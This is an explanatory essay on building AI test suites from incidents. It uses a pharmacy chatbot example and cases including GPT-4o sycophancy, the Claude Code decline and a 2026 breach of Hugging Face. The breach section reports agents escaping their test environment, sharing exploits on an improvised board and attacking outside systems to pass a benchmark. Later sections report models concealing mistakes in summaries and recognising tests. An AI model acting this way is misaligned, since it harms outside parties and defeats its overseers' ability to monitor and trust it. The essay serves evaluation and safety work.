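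The grader is a program that finds the dose in a response, converts millilitres to milligrams and compares the result with the answer key. The pharmacists check it against 60 responses they graded themselves. The program wrongly fails "Your daughter's dose was 375 mg, but your son needs 240 mg" because it reads only the first number. They therefore send any response with two doses to a model grader.

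The company now runs the old and repaired versions on all 150 conversations, using the same harness. On the 100 conversations with a change of patient, the old version fails 34 and the repaired version fails 3. Both do well on the 50 counterparts. If the old version had passed everything, the new items would not have captured the fault, and the repaired version's success on them would not have shown that the repair worked.

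The developers see only the 50 conversations that one pharmacist wrote. The other pharmacist's 50 stay out of training and debugging. If the repaired version fails 1 of the conversations the developers saw and 10 of those they didn't, the company should suspect that the repair depends on the first pharmacist's wording, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Selection bias in collected failures

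A company can save effort by storing every prompt the old model failed on and running only the new model on them, but this makes almost any new model look better than the old one.

Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 10% of the time on every one of 1,000 prompts. A company runs the old model once on each prompt and stores the 100 or so that it fails. The new model then passes about 90 of the stored prompts. The company could announce that it had fixed 90% of its known failures, although the new model is no better than the old one. The prompts were stored because the old model happened to fail them on that run, and the new model still has only a 10% chance of failing each one.

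Rerunning the old model reveals the mistake, because it also passes about 90 of the 100 stored prompts. Each model should fail about 10, with a standard error of 3, so the company should ignore a difference of a few failures between them.

Real collections of incidents contain both chance failures and lasting faults. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts always make the old model fail, and the other 950 do so 5% of the time. One run would record about 98 failures. If those failed prompts were stored as tests, and a repair fixed the 50 lasting faults and changed nothing else, the new model would fail only 2 or 3 of the tests, an apparent improvement of 97%. On a fresh run of all 1,000 prompts, failures would fall from about 98 to 48, a true improvement of about half.

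Requiring each failure to recur before it enters the suite filters out most failures that happened by chance. For example, a prompt that fails 5% of the time has only about a 0.1% chance of failing at least three of five fresh runs.

Rerunning the collection still doesn't make it a random sample of real use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which came from earlier models' failures, predicted the direction of large changes in live misbehaviour only about half the time.

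### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

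OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy in this testing. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

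The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI also used those ratings as one of its measures in A/B tests. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get better ratings in the test, even if its advice is no better. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

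A sycophancy test can avoid relying on approval by changing only whether the user seems to want a positive answer. For example, an evaluator could submit the same weak business plan twice, first as a stranger's work and then as the user's own, adding that the user is about to quit a job to pursue it. The model's judgement of the plan should stay the same. As a control, the evaluator could submit a strong plan in the same two ways, and the model should praise it both times.

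OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also changed the release rule so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, could block a launch even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

Neither of OpenAI's posts reports a result from the new tests. Running them on the withdrawn version would show whether they could have prevented its release. Later data suggest that tracking a problem doesn't guarantee control over it. OpenAI's replay study covered emotional reliance by 2026, yet its actual rate more than doubled with GPT-5.4.

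### The decline in Claude Code

Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026 had three causes, and each got past the tests in its own way.

Anthropic's tests showed that lowering the default amount of reasoning to medium slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter for most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. More test items would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic overestimated how much quality people would give up for speed.

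The bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts of the software and tests of the whole product. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic believes the bug also caused some complaints about usage limits, because each deletion made the system process more of the conversation again.

The instruction to keep responses short limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Engineers found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only after the release, when they removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each one did.

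Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran at that point or the standard error of the drop. If it ran 20 independent evaluations at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. A drop in both models is less likely to be due to chance, and removing one instruction is easy, so Anthropic was right to act. A release rule for making such decisions every week would need a clearer threshold.

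The postmortem contains no later results, so we don't know how many bad changes Anthropic's promised tests of its standing instructions have stopped.

Anthropic tested one remedy on the original fault by giving its automated code reviewer the change that had introduced the reasoning bug, along with the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which code was relevant. A single success also doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms, and engineers would soon ignore a reviewer that flagged a hundred harmless changes for every bug.

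Stella Laurenzo's outside analysis of Claude Code suggests another possible test. According to InfoQ, she examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first towards editing it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her report, but her measure is useful because it doesn't depend on user complaints. A developer could track the share of edits Claude makes without first reading the file, and investigate if it rises.

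InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions were still there after Anthropic announced their removal. The user wrote a workaround that improved Claude's output. InfoQ takes this improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because the workaround also countered several other problems, such as failing to reread source material.

### The breach of Hugging Face

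In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release gate would not have applied to it.

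The test, called ExploitGym, measured whether agents could exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the model's full ability. The score did not measure how far an agent would go to get it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledges that the monitors that read models' written reasoning covered many of OpenAI's training runs but not these evaluations.

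Unsolvable items seem to have made matters worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Auditors already have reason to examine items that every model fails, because the items may be broken. Such items may also be a safety risk, since a capable agent that keeps trying an impossible task may look for an answer outside the test.

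The grader also contributed to the incident. Many agents already had the answer they needed to pass OpenAI's grader. But they had read a public description of the test in which a correct answer was not enough, and some kept attacking Hugging Face to meet a requirement that OpenAI's version didn't check.

OpenAI also missed earlier signs, so the incident was a failure of escalation as much as of testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response". An internal team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet in late May.

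OpenAI has since changed both its tests and its rules:

- A new evaluation measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task while it works on ExploitGym.
- New graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- Alignment tests now extend to models that OpenAI uses only internally, and audits look for kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests don't cover.
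- Monitors must cover all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
- In its technical report, OpenAI also promises thresholds during training that determine whether it contains a problem at once, corrects it during the run or corrects it before the next one.

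The graders for broken tasks need solvable counterparts. A model could otherwise score well by declaring every difficult task impossible.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This moves the decision point from a model's release to its training, where the July incident began.

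In the first results from the new evaluation, a model's tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave it the standing instructions and harness from its public products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no baseline rate. If the baseline were 50%, a hundredfold fall would still leave 5 agents in 1,000 attacking. Even that few could matter, because in July agents shared their discoveries with one another. The evaluation is also built around the task that caused the incident, where improvement is easiest to achieve.

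OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used the investigation to improve its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour, so running the improved monitors on the same incident is like testing a model on its training data.

A better test came on 20 September, when another model in training got limited internet access through a different weakness. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The July repairs had therefore not closed every way out, but OpenAI responded far faster than it had in the spring. It later built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

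Forthcoming outside assessments may give a clearer answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the research organisation Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, while METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

### Suites that only grow

Teams have a good reason to add items after each incident, and people are reluctant to remove old ones because they could be blamed if the fault returns. If the pharmacy adds 150 items per incident and has two incidents a month, its 400-item suite will have 4,000 items after a year.

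Running the 3,600 new items costs money, but false alarms are a bigger problem. If each item has a 0.1% chance of failing at random on a healthy version, the chance of at least one such failure is about 97%. A rule that requires a perfect score would therefore block nearly every release, and staff would learn to approve releases despite failures.

The pharmacy could keep five items for each of the 24 incidents in its release gate. Together, these 120 items would have an 11% chance of a false alarm, and the company can check an alarm by rerunning the failed item. If the mix-up between patients returned at its old rate of 34%, at least one of five independent items would fail about 87% of the time. The remaining items can stay in storage for occasional full runs and for changes to a related part of the product. The company can also retire items for the same reasons as any other regression test,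 such as an outdated answer.

If a suite has 400 ordinary items and 3,600 from incidents, its overall score mostly measures whether last year's faults have stayed fixed, so the pharmacy should report the two groups separately.

### Preparing for the last incident

Tests built from incidents cover only what has already gone wrong. In its account of the July breach, OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble that one. In a later article, summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests for known problems with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for new failures. The results of these searches depend on the agents' methods and resources, and don't show how often a failure happens in practice.

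The pharmacy can make its incident tests cover slightly more failures by writing them for the cause of the incident and for closely related faults. If the chatbot carries one patient's age over to another, it may do the same with an allergy or a pregnancy.

A company can also measure how well its suite anticipates new problems. At the end of the year, it runs its 30 June suite on each version that caused an incident between July and December. If the old suite would have exposed only 3 of 12 incidents, the company must rely mostly on other protections, such as replay tests and gradual releases. This check is possible only if the company keeps the versions that caused incidents.

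Models may also recognise tests that repeat a famous incident. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* reports OpenAI's finding that newer and more capable models show more evaluation awareness, which can make a test overstate or understate how often they misbehave in real use. After a year of news coverage, a model could easily recognise an item about agents, a shared message board and Hugging Face as a test.

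### Training on the new tests

After an incident, developers are right to want to train the model not to repeat it, but test results become harder to interpret when the same material is used for both training and testing. OpenAI, for example, is building training environments that teach models to distrust instructions from unknown agents and to stay within their permissions on long tasks. If its new evaluations use the same kinds of scenarios, scores will improve even if the models have learned little more than how those scenarios usually go.

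The pharmacy's hidden conversations guard against this until developers use failures on them to guide another repair. They then need replacing, like any other hidden items. It helps if someone who knows only the cause, and hasn't seen the original complaint, writes the replacements.

### Incidents that nobody reports

The mother in the example noticed the wrong dose because it didn't match the label on the bottle. Other parents may not have checked. Once the pharmacy knows the cause, it can search a month of stored conversations for those where the patient changes. If it found 2,000, about 700 might contain a wrong dose, even though the pharmacy received only one complaint.

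People are also more likely to report faults that annoy them. Slow responses and forgotten instructions bring complaints, but many users enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery. When another program receives the output, there may be nobody to complain. InfoQ quotes a commenter who makes this point about automated coding, where a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later. A test suite based only on complaints is therefore likely to miss faults that users enjoy or don't see.

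Companies may also leave known incidents unpublished. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later explained that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. For a test maker, that resemblance is a reason to publish, because a repeated failure shows that earlier measures didn't work or that the behaviour is common.

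In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework came with six reports, including one about a model that concealed mistakes in summaries of its own work. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as conceding that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

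Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline, so the most instructive incidents may take the longest to appear. OpenAI also warns that the reports don't show how often misbehaviour occurs. In one case it found 27 instances of a model inserting its own instructions into summaries, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing how many summaries it checked.

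In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing warning signs and of using a flawed test environment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

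### Incident databases and reporting duties

Test makers outside the large companies have to rely on public records. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm and near misses involving AI, mostly from the press. By 2026 it listed more than 1,300 incidents. An entry usually describes what happened, who was affected and which companies were involved. It rarely includes the full prompt, the model version or the settings, because journalists seldom have them.

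An outsider can therefore use the database to choose topics for a test suite but usually can't reproduce the original failure. The pharmacy might read about another company's chatbot that mixed up two customers and write its own test items about mix-ups, but it wouldn't know whether those items would have caught the other company's fault. LiveSecBench, the Chinese safety benchmark, is one of the clearer examples of this approach, as it turns public incidents into test questions.

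The law also requires some incident reports that the public doesn't see. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Both laws focus on severe harm, so they probably wouldn't cover the decline in Claude Code or a wrong dose that a mother noticed in time.

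Neither law requires a developer to turn an incident into a test. The nearest link is indirect, through risk assessments. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how its practices match the two sets of rules, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to its risk assessments. An assessment could lead to a new evaluation, but it could equally lead only to a tighter safeguard.

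Almost all the evidence that incidents become tests comes from developers' accounts of their own failures. OpenAI's sycophancy tests and its ExploitGym evaluation followed known incidents, and OpenAI says it normally turns reproducible failures into evaluations. No comparable public example began with a report to a regulator. Regulators could make one possible by asking for the details that the pharmacy saved at the start of its investigation, the name of the test that now covers the fault, and the old version's score on that test.
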